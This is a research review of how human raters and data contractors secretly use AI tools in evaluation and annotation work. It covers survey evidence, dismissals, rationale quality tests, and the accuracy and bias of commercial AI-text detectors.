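# Detecting and preventing AI use by human raters in evaluation studies

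## Raters, rationales and the ways AI enters the work

In an evaluation study, people called raters judge things that no instrument can measure, such as whether a chatbot's answer is helpful, whether a web page is relevant to a search topic, or which of two stories is better written. Researchers use these judgements as a standard for testing AI models, as training data, or as evidence of what people think. All three uses assume that a person made the judgements. Many studies also ask each rater for a rationale, a short written justification of the label or score.

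Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, any rater with a browser has been able to have an AI model write the rationale, or make the judgement as well. Undisclosed AI use means using an AI tool for rating work when the study's rules forbid it or without telling the researchers. It is common enough to matter. In *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025) found that 34% of participants from one online platform had used AI tools to help answer open-ended survey questions.

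### Who rates, and what they hand in

Much of the research concerns crowd workers, who sign up on a platform such as Amazon Mechanical Turk or Prolific and take short tasks, usually for a fixed price each. The researcher never meets them. *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing* (Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues, 2020) describes the process as largely opaque, since only the final labels are visible. Researchers therefore screen workers by their record. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025), a study of how people rate the plausibility of answers, accepted only US residents on Prolific with at least an undergraduate degree and an approval rate of 99 to 100%. An approval rate shows that earlier clients accepted the work, but not who did it or whether they used AI.

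Piece rates can also underpay workers by accident. For one part of *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for models that give reasons for their outputs, researchers paid Mechanical Turk workers $1.50 per document and then found that a document took 21 minutes on average, which gave an unintended rate of about $4.30 an hour. Workers on such a task gain a good deal from anything that helps them finish faster.

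Contractors of AI training firms do similar work on a larger scale and under stricter rules. In *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (404 Media, September 2026), the journalist Joseph Cox describes contractors who read real ChatGPT conversations, then rate and critique the replies. Some projects have more than ten thousand contractors, according to an internal document Cox obtained. The workforce includes laid-off professionals, underemployed writers, people with full-time jobs elsewhere and recent graduates with advanced degrees, according to Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026). Contractors caught using AI can lose their jobs. Mercor, one of the firms, told Cox that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI.

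AI developers have used both groups. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers choose values and data for their models, reports that Anthropic moved from Mechanical Turk workers, whom it did not filter by label quality, to outside "data work platforms" that engage and manage the workers.

Volunteer experts, such as a doctor or an academic who scores outputs for a colleague's study, have no fee to maximise, but they are short of time. There is little evidence on whether they use AI. The closest comes from *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 155 researchers about AI use by crowd workers. Nine of the researchers said they had used generative AI to fill in parts of the survey. Nobody had asked them not to, and they were answering questions rather than rating, so this is weak evidence of how volunteers behave under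 a ban.

Expert raters pose a different problem because researchers tend to trust them. For another part of its data, *ERASER* hired four medical professionals at about $13 per document. Only one of them marked each of the 125 documents, which the paper considered appropriate given the raters' expertise, so a doubtful rating can't be compared with a second rating of the same document. Some projects also recruit raters from several sources. *OpenCUA* (2025), which builds agents that operate computers, recruited the team's own students, students from other universities, annotation companies and Prolific workers, so a single dataset can contain work by people with quite different temptations to use AI.

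Raters' judgments take a few standard forms. A label puts an item in a category, a score places it on a scale, and a preference picks the better of two items. *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste* (2026) uses preferences as its main task. Expert raters choose the better item of a pair under a written rubric, and the majority vote becomes the correct answer. Because the correct answer in such a design comes only from the votes, no outside fact can expose a copied vote.

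*Human-annotated rationales and explainable text classification* (Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes extractive from abstractive rationales. An extractive rationale is a passage the rater highlights or copies from the item. An abstractive rationale is free text in the rater's own words. Abstractive rationales are harder to evaluate and easier for a chatbot to write.

### Why studies ask for rationales

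The first purpose of asking for rationales is to make raters think. Kutlu and colleagues tested this by asking Mechanical Turk workers to rate how relevant a web page was to a search topic. In one version, the workers also pasted in two or three sentences from the page that supported their rating. Across the study's 10,000 or so judgements, the version with rationales gave better ratings even when the researchers ignored the rationales. Workers who had done at least 20 of the tasks took only slightly longer with a rationale, averaging 29 seconds rather than 27.

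Rationales also let a researcher check the work. A random click looks the same as a considered one, but a rater who has to justify a random click must invent a reason. Kutlu and colleagues hypothesised that inventing a plausible rationale would take at least as much effort as honest work. That was a reasonable assumption in 2020, but a chatbot can now supply a plausible reason for any label in seconds, and the rater who uses it also skips the reflection that made rationales worth asking for. Extractive rationales keep some of their value because software can compare the passages that different raters chose, though a model can select passages too.

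Even before chatbots, asking raters for rationales worked as a check only if someone read them carefully. *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales* (2022) reports that in one widely used set of crowd-written explanations, "Rivers flow trough [sic] valleys" was the rationale for 119 of 1,221 questions. It seemed to fit only one of them. A rationale unrelated to its item is primarily a sign of low effort rather than AI use.

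The remaining purpose of rationales is to explain disagreement. When two raters differ, the labels alone cannot show whether one was careless, the instructions were ambiguous, or the two see the matter differently. Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues (2018), in *Crowd vs. Expert*, collected roughly 25,000 crowd judgements on 5,000 document-topic pairs and used the rationales to study why assessors disagree. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite a legal classification project in which the rationales revealed two groups of raters, one that reasoned about the document as a whole and one that gave the bare minimum. Model-written text tends to vary less than human writing, so rationales written by a model would make such groups harder to tell apart.

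### Four degrees of AI use

*Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2026) places AI use by study participants on a continuum with no clear cut-offs, from a person getting some help with a response to software doing the whole study. Four points on this continuum are useful to distinguish in rating work.

**Polishing.** The rater decides, writes the reasons, and has a tool correct the grammar or translate the text. Velutharambath and colleagues asked researchers when AI use by crowd workers would be acceptable. Of the 120 who answered, 22 named polishing and 14 said it was never acceptable. Instructions for OpenAI's contractors, obtained by Cox, forbid reviewers, who check other contractors' ratings, from using even Grammarly or AI translation. One reason for such a strict rule is that even light editing by a model can change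 a text's meaning and voice. Polishing also makes an honest rationale harder to distinguish from a machine-written one.

**Drafting the rationale.** The rater prefers answer B, then asks a model to explain why B is better. The initial preference is the rater's own, but reading the model's explanation before submitting may lead the rater to change the label. In the experiment behind *Arguments that Alter Minds*, people rated how plausible an answer was, read a model's rationale, and rated the answer again. The rationales swayed their ratings.

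**Taking the judgement from the model.** The rater pastes both answers into a chatbot and enters its choice. Janet Xu, one of the researchers behind the 34% figure, finds this kind of use more worrying than people using AI to express a view they already hold. She told Zulkey (2024), in *AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate*, that the model then supplies "a common tendency" instead of one person's viewpoint. In a milder version, the rater reads the model's suggestion before deciding and agrees with it. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (2026), on labelling in education research, warns that such suggestions can lower human accuracy when the model is wrong.

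A rater who takes a label from a chatbot can still write the rationale unaided, but that rationale will often be poor. *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?* (2023) had raters justify only labels they had chosen themselves, partly because people make mistakes when they explain other people's choices. A rater explaining a chatbot's choice is in much the same position.

A rater can leave the whole task to an AI agent, which opens the study, clicks through the consent form and answers every question, while the rater collects the payment.

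The harm from each degree of AI use depends on what the study needs from its raters. If a study keeps only the labels, polishing does no harm, and drafting does little if the rater really chooses the label before the AI drafts the rationale. If the rationales are themselves the data, as in work on how people reason or why they disagree, drafting ruins them and polishing removes some of their variety. AI use does the least harm in tasks with a checkable answer, because who looked up a date doesn't affect whether it is correct. Ten of the 120 researchers accepted AI help with factual or non-subjective tasks. In tasks about opinion, taste or personal experience, the AI's judgement replaces the human judgement the study is meant to measure. An agent does the same and also falsifies everything the study records about who the rater is.

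Copied labels do the most harm in a study that uses human labels to test a model, because the model may then be graded partly against its own output. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), which measures how often model-made labels lead researchers to false conclusions, found that even 100 human labels guard against false findings better than elaborate statistical corrections of the model's labels, but this only holds if raters didn't use AI to produce those 100 labels.

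*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured how large the distortion can get. In the study, 410 raters assigned themes to quotes from community conversations. Five raters labelled each quote, and a majority of three decided. Some raters worked unaided, and others saw labels that a model had suggested. On one of their two datasets, the researchers then scored GPT-4 against each set of human labels using F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of the model's labels that are right with the share of the right labels it finds. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the unaided raters and 0.79 against raters who had seen its suggestions as text, although its own labels were the same in both comparisons. The number of quotes assigned the theme "Basing decisions on data" also rose from 4 to 19. These raters were shown the suggestions openly and could reject any of them.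 A rater who consults a chatbot to save time has less reason to reject what it suggests.

### Why agreement between raters raises no alarm

Researchers usually judge the quality of ratings by how often raters agree with one another. An invented example shows how copying can slip past that check. Suppose one fifth of the raters copy a model. Honest human labels agree with the model 60% of the time and copied labels 95% (copiers sometimes slip, or overrule it). Measured agreement between "humans" and the model is then

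0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 95% = 67%.

The model appears seven points closer to human judgement than it is. Now take agreement between raters. Two honest raters agree 65% of the time, a copier and an honest rater 60%, and two copiers 95%. If the study pairs raters at random, 64% of pairs are both honest, 32% are mixed and 4% are both copiers:

0.64 × 65% + 0.32 × 60% + 0.04 × 95% = 64.6%.

Without any copying, agreement would have been 65%, and no researcher would notice the difference. The mixed pairs lower agreement a little, the rare pairs of copiers raise it a lot, and the two effects nearly cancel. With these numbers, agreement never drops below 64%, however many raters copy, and it returns to exactly 65% when a quarter of them do. If half copy, it rises to 70%, which most researchers would take as good news. Measured agreement with the model is then 77.5%.

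Heavy copying can therefore show up as suspiciously high agreement. In the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, every aided rater saw the same suggestions, and the share of GPT-4's labels that all five raters also gave rose from 8% to as much as 38%. When only a minority of raters copy, agreement does not look suspiciously high. If one fifth of raters copy and each item has three raters, copiers are the majority on about one item in ten, so a majority vote does not remove their influence.

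### Detection rate, false-positive rate and base rate

Detecting AI use therefore requires purpose-built methods, and all of them miss some AI use and wrongly flag some honest work. A method's detection rate is the share of AI use that it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of honest work that it flags. How likely a flag is to be correct also depends on the base rate, the share of all ratings that involve undisclosed AI use, which is a property of the raters rather than the method.

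If a model wrote 100 of 1,000 rationales, the base rate is 10%. A method with a detection rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5% would flag 80 of those 100 and 45 of the 900 honest ones, so 36% of its 125 flags would be wrong. At a base rate of 2%, the same method would flag 16 of the 20 AI rationales and 49 of the 980 honest ones. A researcher who withheld payment for every flagged rationale would then reject about three honest rationales for every AI-written one.

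## What researchers and raters report

The most direct way to learn how many raters use AI is to ask researchers and raters. Both groups confirm that it happens, even on projects that forbid it. Neither can give a reliable base rate, because researchers are counting suspected cases and raters may not admit to everything they do.

### What researchers have seen

Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed researchers online from 15 August 2025 to 15 March 2026. They advertised the survey on social media and mailing lists, shared it with personal contacts, and emailed people who had recently published on crowdsourcing in natural language processing. Of the 401 people who opened the survey, 162 completed it. The team removed one person who had not consented and anyone who finished in under two minutes, leaving 155 respondents.

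Of the 155 researchers, 100 had themselves collected free-text answers from crowd workers. Fifty-eight of them had used crowd workers to evaluate model outputs, and 45 had used them to annotate or code material for qualitative analysis. Of the 100, 44 said they had observed AI-written responses in their data.

The 44 researchers who said they had observed AI use had mostly only suspected it. Nine had workers who volunteered that they had used an AI tool. The most common signs were a writing style that seemed like AI and unusually fast completion, each cited by 28 researchers. Nineteen had noticed overly fluent or generic answers, 14 had noticed very similar answers from several workers, and 14 had found leftover formatting marks of the kind chatbots produce. Only five had used a text detector. Leftover formatting is fairly hard to explain away, but judgements about style are opinions, and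 the survey had no way to check whether the researchers were right.

Of the researchers with over five years of crowdsourcing experience, 60% had seen AI use, a significantly higher share than among those with one or two years. Velutharambath and colleagues take this as a sign that some of the 56 researchers who saw none had AI text in their data and missed it. That is plausible, because anyone with more than five years' experience started before ChatGPT and knows what unaided answers looked like. But experienced researchers have probably also run more studies, which gives them more chances to see AI use, and the survey can't separate the two explanations. A researcher's discipline made no detectable difference.

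Of the 44 researchers who saw AI text, 41 had expected AI use before they collected any data, and 31 of those had taken precautions. Twenty-one warned workers against AI, 19 added attention checks (simple questions that catch people who aren't reading), ten disabled copying and pasting, and six added CAPTCHAs (puzzles that keep out bots). These figures are little help in judging whether the precautions work, because the paper gives no matching figures for the researchers who saw no AI text.

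Five of these researchers did not know what precautions to take. They were half of the ten who had expected AI use and done nothing about it, though the paper's abstract can give the impression that they were half of the whole group.

Researchers handled suspect responses in different ways, and some used more than one. Twenty-five excluded the responses from the data, 12 kept them with a label, and 11 set them aside for separate analysis. Six kept them without any special treatment, so later users of those datasets can't know which responses were suspect. As for the workers, 17 researchers rejected submissions, 17 blocked people from further work, and 7 withheld payment. Thirteen took no action, which is understandable when the main evidence is an impression of someone's writing.

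The survey also asked how AI-written text affects research that relies on human writing. Among the 127 answers, the most common worry, raised by 29 people, was that results would no longer be valid. Twenty-four people said that responses become more alike. Among the few who were less troubled, four discussed how new cheating by crowd workers is, and two thought crowdsourced data was already so poor that AI would not make it much worse.

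The figure of 44% may be too high or too low. Participants were self-selected, and Velutharambath and colleagues acknowledge that researchers who see AI use as a problem were more likely to take part, which would inflate the figure. Researchers may also have missed some AI text, which would lower it.

A larger problem is that the figure counts researchers, and a researcher who spotted even one AI-written answer is included in the 44. If just 2% of crowd workers used AI, a study with 100 workers would still have an 87% chance of including at least one of them. The survey result is therefore compatible with a very low rate of AI use among workers, but also with a high rate that many researchers fail to notice.

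Nine respondents, 5.8% of a sample that had volunteered to discuss the problem, admitted using AI on the survey itself. The team excluded their answers from its analysis of what researchers think AI does to the data.

### Contractors dismissed for using AI

Evidence about contractors at AI training firms comes mainly from journalists and their anonymous sources. Cox (2026) reports in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* that contractors on one OpenAI project summarise what a ChatGPT user's prompt seems to ask for before they rate the replies. A chatbot can do every step of this work. The prompts sometimes contain personal details despite OpenAI's filtering, so a contractor who pastes one into an outside chatbot may be sharing a stranger's private conversation with another company.

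Eight days later Cox reported that firms working for OpenAI had dismissed several contractors for using AI. He had spoken to three contractors on various OpenAI projects, two of whom said they knew of such dismissals. One called AI use "pretty much the one thing that will get you kicked off ASAP" and said "tons" had been caught in a group of thousands, which could mean 1% or 20%.

Reviewers, the contractors who check other contractors' work, receive written guidance on catching AI use. They may not run GPTZero or any other text detector, because such tools "are not reliable". They should judge the overall pattern of someone's work instead of relying on one clue. They must also not tell a contractor why they suspect AI, since people who know the signs can hide them more easily. The signs are close to those that academic researchers rely on: repetitive words, punctuation typical of AI, and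 work submitted very quickly.

When the grounds are kept secret, an honest contractor has no good way to answer the charge. Reviewers also have few ways to find out when they are wrong. One contractor told Cox that people often post an example in a shared Slack channel and ask whether it is AI, and that "usually the answer is yes". People presumably post the examples that already look suspicious, and the colleagues who answer judge by the same impressions.

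Two of the contractors Cox interviewed worked for Mercor. The company told him that its contracts strictly prohibit using AI models to complete projects and that it invests heavily in tools to detect misuse. Its statement did not include the number of contractors it has removed.

One of Cox's sources, a contractor who had used AI while helping to train OpenAI's models, showed him what they said was their termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. "I'm not a bad person or worker," the contractor said. "I just needed a little boost." This admission is stronger evidence than a reviewer's suspicion, because the contractor had already lost the job and had little to gain by inventing it, but it comes from only one person.

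*Njerëzit e punësuar për të stërvitur AI pranojnë se po përdorin AI* (Benja, 2026), an Albanian news report from July 2026, summarises an earlier investigation by *New Scientist* magazine, which found that many people paid to train the most advanced models use chatbots such as ChatGPT to do the work, against company rules. A forum thread started by Infrapink quotes passages that appear to come from the same investigation. In them, a worker under the pseudonym Alice feels "not in the slightest" guilty. She tells the chatbot to avoid the usual marks of AI writing and believes that only "the sloppiest of users" get caught.

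If Alice is right, dismissals are a poor guide to how many contractors use AI, because the firms mostly catch the careless ones. Another worker in the thread, Bob, used AI illicitly on tasks for the training platform Outlier, which then promoted him to a role catching others who did the same. Bob recalls that managers wavered between tolerating some AI use and banning it outright. These quotations are second-hand and deserve less weight than Cox's interviews, but Bob's story illustrates how a reviewer can be a poor safeguard against AI use.

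*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) reports a better-documented case. Annotators chose the plan they preferred from each pair of AI-generated research plans. During a pilot, the researchers caught one annotator using an AI model. They then added warnings and hidden traps to the guidelines, and told the annotation service to communicate and enforce a strict ban on AI use. If nobody had noticed, the study would have recorded a model's preference between two model-written plans as an expert's. Research teams have little to gain from publishing such incidents, so other studies may well have had similar ones and left them out.

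### The reasons raters give

Raters tend to tell researchers that they use AI for help with writing. Zulkey reports that participants surveyed by Zhang and colleagues most often said they used AI because they needed help expressing their thoughts. Many also used it when they found a study's instructions unclear. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) cites 17 interviews with online study participants, conducted by Schirra and colleagues, as finding that people used AI to polish their answers rather than create them.

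People who admit to something others regard as cheating will probably give respectable reasons like these. Janet Xu told Zulkey that many participants who never used AI on surveys gave moral reasons for not using it. Those who did use it therefore had some reason to present their use as harmless. The contractors, who spoke anonymously to journalists, were blunter.

Raters who are paid by the task have a financial incentive to finish quickly, but researchers and journalists cite money as a reason for AI use more readily than raters do. *Redefining Research Crowdsourcing* (2025) suggests that crowd workers may use AI because their work is precarious.

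There is good evidence that this kind of work pays poorly. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the US union Communications Workers of America and the advocacy group TechEquity, draws on a survey of 160 American data workers. They earned a median of $15 an hour for a median of 29 paid hours a week. About a quarter (26%) spent more than eight hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid for time when no tasks were available. A worker on the median wage and hours who also waits eight unpaid hours makes less than $12 for each hour at the computer. A union has an interest in publicising poor conditions. These conditions might give raters a reason to hurry, but the figures don't measure how many use a chatbot to do the work.

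**Time pressure.** Workers who have too little time or training for a task have a reason to consult a chatbot. Some firms give workers an estimated time for each task. In the union's survey, more than half of the workers who had such estimates felt they were often too short to do the task accurately. 87% said they regularly received tasks for which they had not been adequately trained.

It is less clear that AI saves raters time. In Xu and Malkin's online survey about drones and privacy, the participants they suspected of using AI took a median of about ten minutes, compared with about six for everyone else. The difference was not statistically significant, but it does not suggest that the suspected AI users finished early. Copying questions into an AI tool and answers back takes time, which some people may accept to avoid having to think.

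**Tedium.** "I felt no joy in the work," the dismissed OpenAI contractor told Cox. Crowd workers also have reason to be bored: 40% of the participants in the survey by Zhang and colleagues had taken seven or more surveys in the previous 24 hours. Writing a thoughtful answer to an open question must be tiresome after that many. Yet people who were newer to Prolific were more likely to report using AI, which fatigue alone would not predict. Perhaps long-standing users had learned to value their standing on the platform, or not to admit using AI.

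Boredom can also lead raters to give bad ratings without using AI. Cox spoke to a contractor for various AI companies who sometimes chose the worst response on purpose, or chose at random, to sabotage the models. These ratings are as worthless as ratings copied from AI, and a search for AI-written text would not find them.

**Writing in a second language.** An earlier version of *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (Rilla and colleagues, 2025) lists translation and help with wording among the ways participants use AI. A translation tool may help a rater who understands the task but has difficulty writing in English give a rationale that is closer to what they think. Six of the 120 researchers who told Velutharambath and colleagues when AI use is acceptable mentioned support for non-native speakers. The number of raters who use AI for this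 reason is unknown. Many studies, including Xu and Malkin's, recruit only people living in the United States, and such samples are poorly suited to finding these raters.

Researchers and workers may also disagree about whether AI help is wrong. *Redefining Research Crowdsourcing* describes a system in which a personalised AI model, or digital twin, takes on part of a crowd worker's tasks. Researchers were generally sceptical about using AI in their studies, and crowd workers were less so. A rater who sees AI as an ordinary writing tool may not think its use needs to be disclosed.

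### Checking admissions against behaviour

The most quoted figure for AI use by participants is 34%, from a survey by Zhang and colleagues of about 800 people on Prolific. They promised participants that admitting to AI use would not affect their eligibility for future studies, and asked about their habits across surveys. About a quarter said they sometimes used AI for help with writing, and fewer than 10% said they used it very frequently.

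It would therefore be a mistake to read the result as "a third of answers are AI-written". Suppose that the 25% who sometimes use AI do so in one survey out of ten, and that another 9% use it in half of theirs. AI would then play a part in

0.25 × 10% + 0.09 × 50% = 7%

of completed surveys. The frequencies in this example are guesses, and different guesses would give anything from 2 or 3% to nearly 34%. The survey does not settle which is right.

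Men, Black participants, Republicans and people with college degrees were among the groups that reported more AI use. If these groups did use AI more, AI-written answers would distort their results more than those of other groups, which matters in studies that compare groups. But they may only have been more candid about their use, and researchers cannot tell which from self-reports alone.

Reported AI use seems to depend more on the platform than on when researchers ask. *Generative AI in Crowdwork for Web and Social Media Research* (Christoforou, Demartini and Otterbacher, 2024) surveyed workers on Mechanical Turk, Prolific and Clickworker at two points in time. Reported use did not change between the two surveys, but workers on Mechanical Turk reported using AI much more often than those on the other two platforms. The surveys are more than two years old, and AI tools have since become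 far more capable and more widely used.

Xu and Malkin compared what participants admitted with what they did, which the other surveys could not do. In July and August 2025 they recruited 250 people for their drone survey, 150 from Prolific and 100 from Mechanical Turk. Software recorded what participants typed, copied and pasted. They suspected AI use when someone either copied the survey's text and pasted in outside text, or pasted at least once for every open question. At the end they asked each participant whether AI had helped with the survey, and promised that the answer would not affect payment.

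None of the 150 Prolific participants admitted using AI, but pasting records suggested that five of them had, including four of the 50 who took the basic version of the survey. The suspected rate in that group was 8%, though with only 50 people the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 19%.

The results on Mechanical Turk were very different. Of the 49 people who took the same basic version there, 19 said they had used AI. The pasting records suggested that 39 had, but only 17 of those 39 admitted it, even though their pay was guaranteed.

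The remaining two people said they had used AI, although their pasting gave no sign of it. They may have used it in a way the software missed, or they may have clicked an answer at random. Xu and Malkin point out that the answer indicates poor data in either case. They also found that about 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses, which may mean that some worked together or that one person ran several accounts. A high rate among 49 accounts could then reflect the habits of fewer than 49 people.

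In principle, a researcher who knew how honest participants were could work back from admissions to the true rate. If *a* is the share of all participants who say they used AI, *d* the share of real users who say so, and *f* the share of non-users who say so, then the true rate is

(*a* − *f*) / (*d* − *f*).

If the pasting records on Mechanical Turk are correct, *a* is 39%, *d* is 17 out of 39, or 44%, and *f* is 2 out of 10, or 20%. The formula then necessarily gives 80%, because 39 of the 49 participants were suspected users. On Prolific, where *a* is zero, the same *d* and *f* give an impossible negative rate, so the correction for Mechanical Turk does not work there.

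The study also did not establish how honest AI users on Prolific are. Xu and Malkin identified only five suspected AI users there and had no independent proof that any of them had used AI. Even if 40% of AI users on Prolific were willing to admit it, there would be about a one in thirteen chance that none of the five would. Researchers would need to compare admissions with behaviour for far more users, on the platform they mean to study, before they could estimate a base rate of AI use from survey answers.

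## Signs in the text and in the typing

Surveys only reveal the AI use that raters admit to, so researchers also look for signs of it in the raters' work. They can examine the wording of a rationale and records of how the rater produced it, such as how long they took and whether they pasted the text in all at once.

### Four tests for a rationale

Take an invented item. A study asks which of two chatbot answers is safer to follow, and the question is how much paracetamol a healthy adult may take for a headache. Answer A recommends one or two 500 mg tablets up to four times a day, at least four hours apart. Answer B is friendlier and better laid out, but it recommends two tablets every two hours. Over a full day that could come to 24 tablets, three times the usual limit of eight. Three raters all choose A and give these rationales:

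- Specific: "B has you taking two tablets every two hours. That's up to 24 a day and the limit is 8."
- Generic: "Answer A is more accurate and comprehensive, while Answer B lacks important details and could mislead users."
- Off-point: "Answer B starts by reassuring you about the headache and puts the doses in bullet points, so it is easy to follow."

Four questions help tell them apart. Would the rationale fit another item equally well? Does it point to a passage? Does it support the rater's label? Does it address the study's criterion, which here is safety?

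| Rationale | Fits other items? | Points to a passage? | Supports the label? | Addresses the criterion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Generic | Yes | No | Yes | Loosely |
| Off-point | No | Yes | No | No |

AI use can produce both kinds of bad rationale. A rater who asks a chatbot why A is better without pasting in the answers will get a generic rationale. A rater who pastes in the answers but not the study's question may get remarks about tone and layout.

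Honest raters also fail these tests. Someone on their fortieth item of the day may write "A is more accurate" because it is true and they are too tired to say more. Others keep a few stock sentences in a file to save typing, and people writing in a second language often reuse phrases they know are correct. A rationale may contradict its label only because the rater mixed up A and B.

Sometimes raters give vague explanations because of how the study is worded. Herrewijnen and colleagues quote instructions containing only the question "why do you think so?", which gives raters little reason to cite a passage. If the rubric has raters choose the "better" answer, they can reasonably mention tone.

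The tests also miss careful AI use. A current chatbot that receives both answers and the criterion will almost certainly spot the wrong dose, and its rationale will pass all four tests. The tests check whether a rationale is useful, which is worth knowing whoever wrote it. Researchers can discard labels with abnormal rationales, a practice that Herrewijnen and colleagues describe, without deciding whether AI was involved. A single failure is weak evidence of AI use. Rationales that are generic from the first item are more suspicious, since fatigue can't explain them.

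### How AI-written judgements differ from human ones

Much of the research on AI-written judgements concerns peer review, in which unpaid experts score a scientific paper and write what amounts to a long rationale for the score. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading AI conference, publishes its reviews, so researchers can study them in large numbers.

In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) had AI agents review 60 papers submitted to ICLR 2026. The agents reused questions that would fit any paper. "How does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 22% of the papers, and GPT-5.1's most common stock phrase appeared in its reviews of 13%. No comparable phrase reached 1% in the conference's real reviews.

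The AI reviews also resembled one another more than the human reviews did. The researchers converted each review into a list of numbers representing its meaning and calculated how similar the lists were, with 1 as the maximum. Reviews of the same paper averaged 0.81 when people wrote them and 0.88 when AI did. When the researchers compared only the sections on weaknesses and questions, the human average fell to 0.66 but the AI average fell only to 0.84, so the AI reviews were similar in their criticisms as well as their format.

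These differences are smaller in real reviews. Among all 75,800 reviews for ICLR 2026, reviews of different papers had an average similarity of 0.486 if a text detector had labelled them fully AI-written and 0.467 otherwise. The most common stock phrase appeared in 0.8% of a sample of the AI-labelled reviews, compared with 0.5% for the rest. Real reviewers presumably use many models and prompts, while the agents worked from a fixed set-up. Raters in a study are more like the real reviewers, so searching for repeated phrases will probably catch far fewer raters who use AI than the experiment suggests.

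*Sem-Detect* (Duarte, Tufts and colleagues, 2026) uses the similarity of AI criticisms to distinguish reviews in which AI made the judgements from those in which a person made them and AI polished the wording. The software splits a review into single claims and compares them with the claims that several AI models make about the same paper. In tests, it identified 91% of AI reviews, but only 67% of those written by models it had not been trained on. It mistook fewer than 1% of unaided human reviews and fewer than 3.5% of AI-polished ones for AI-written. It also classed 35% of unaided human reviews as polished, so it would not help enforce a ban on polishing.

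A researcher could adapt this method by having a few models write rationales for every item and looking for raters whose points always match the models' points. It would not work on the paracetamol item, where any competent rater and any good model will mention the dose. It should work better on items where people notice different things, such as a pair of short stories, and over many items by the same rater. Even then, raters may make the same points because they all read the same worked example in the instructions.

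### Text detectors

A text detector scores a passage and labels it AI-written if the score passes some threshold. Some detectors use a language model to measure how surprising the words are (perplexity) and how much the surprise varies through the text (burstiness). AI text tends to be low on both. Others are classifiers trained on large collections of human and AI writing to tell the two apart. According to Epoch AI, a research group, the commercial detector GPTZero relies on perplexity and burstiness, while its competitors Pangram and Originality.ai are trained classifiers. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) points out that none of them can back up a verdict the way a plagiarism checker can, by producing the copied source.

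The best commercial detectors are now very accurate on passages of a few hundred words. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020, ranging from novels to restaurant reviews, and had four AI models write counterparts. Pangram wrongly flagged at most 1% of the human passages in any genre and missed at most 2% of the AI ones. GPTZero wrongly flagged at most 2.4% and missed at most 7%. RoBERTa, an older open-source detector, wrongly flagged between 31% and 78% of human passages, depending on genre. The researchers set each detector's threshold to suit these same passages, so the error rates are somewhat lower than they would be on new text.

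They also suggest a sensible way to choose a detector. The user decides the highest tolerable false-positive rate (the "policy cap"), then adjusts each detector's threshold to stay under it and compares how much AI text each one catches. With a cap of 0.5%, only Pangram still caught nearly all the AI text.

Epoch AI tested the versions of Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai available in June 2026 on 495 human passages of about 500 words. Originality.ai flagged 4% of them. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none, though with a sample of this size their true false-positive rates could still be as high as about 0.6%. All three detectors caught at least 99% of AI passages written from a simple prompt. But when a model first read five samples of an author's work and imitated the style, they missed 10% to 18% of the passages, and about a quarter or more of the scientific ones. A rater could do the same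 by showing a chatbot a few of their own old rationales.

**Short texts.** Many rationales are only a sentence or two long. Jabarian and Imas looked separately at passages of under 50 words, including about 160 written by people. Originality.ai gave no score for some of them. GPTZero missed up to 13% of AI-written Amazon reviews of this length, depending on the model that wrote them. Pangram missed no more than 1.5% and wrongly flagged 1.9% of the human ones. But no detector could tell who wrote a rationale like "A is more accurate", because it has none of the style that even a 40-word product review has.

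**Edited and mixed texts.** In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) asked an AI model to improve the prose of 642 academic abstracts. Pangram flagged 64% of the improved abstracts from 2013 to 2015 and 80% of those from 2023 to 2025. GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%. Neither had flagged any of the original 2013 to 2015 abstracts. Whether these flags are errors depends on the rules. They would be correct for OpenAI's contractors, who are not allowed to use even Grammarly, but in a study that allows polishing, people would be accused of something permitted. The score alone does not show which kind of AI use took place.

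The researchers then ran the AI rewrites through Undetectable AI, a "humanizer" that rewords text to evade detectors. Pangram and GPTZero missed more than 96% of the reworded texts. A year earlier, Jabarian and Imas had found that a different humanizer, StealthGPT, evaded GPTZero about half the time or more but had little effect on Pangram's accuracy. A detector's success against one humanizer is evidently a poor guide to how it will perform against another.

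Detectors also disagree. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compared Pangram and GPTZero on 1,000 news articles, half of which Pangram had labeled AI-written. The two disagreed on 118 articles, and in 108 of those cases Pangram labeled the article AI-written while GPTZero labeled it human-written. A study's estimate of AI use can therefore depend noticeably on which detector it uses.

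### Are detectors biased against non-native writers?

*Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (Liang, 2025) recounts the best-known evidence of bias, an experiment first published in 2023. Seven detectors judged 91 essays that people had written for TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. The detectors were almost perfect on the American essays, but on average they wrongly flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays as AI-generated. The essays that all seven flagged had especially low perplexity, probably because writers with a smaller vocabulary choose more predictable words.

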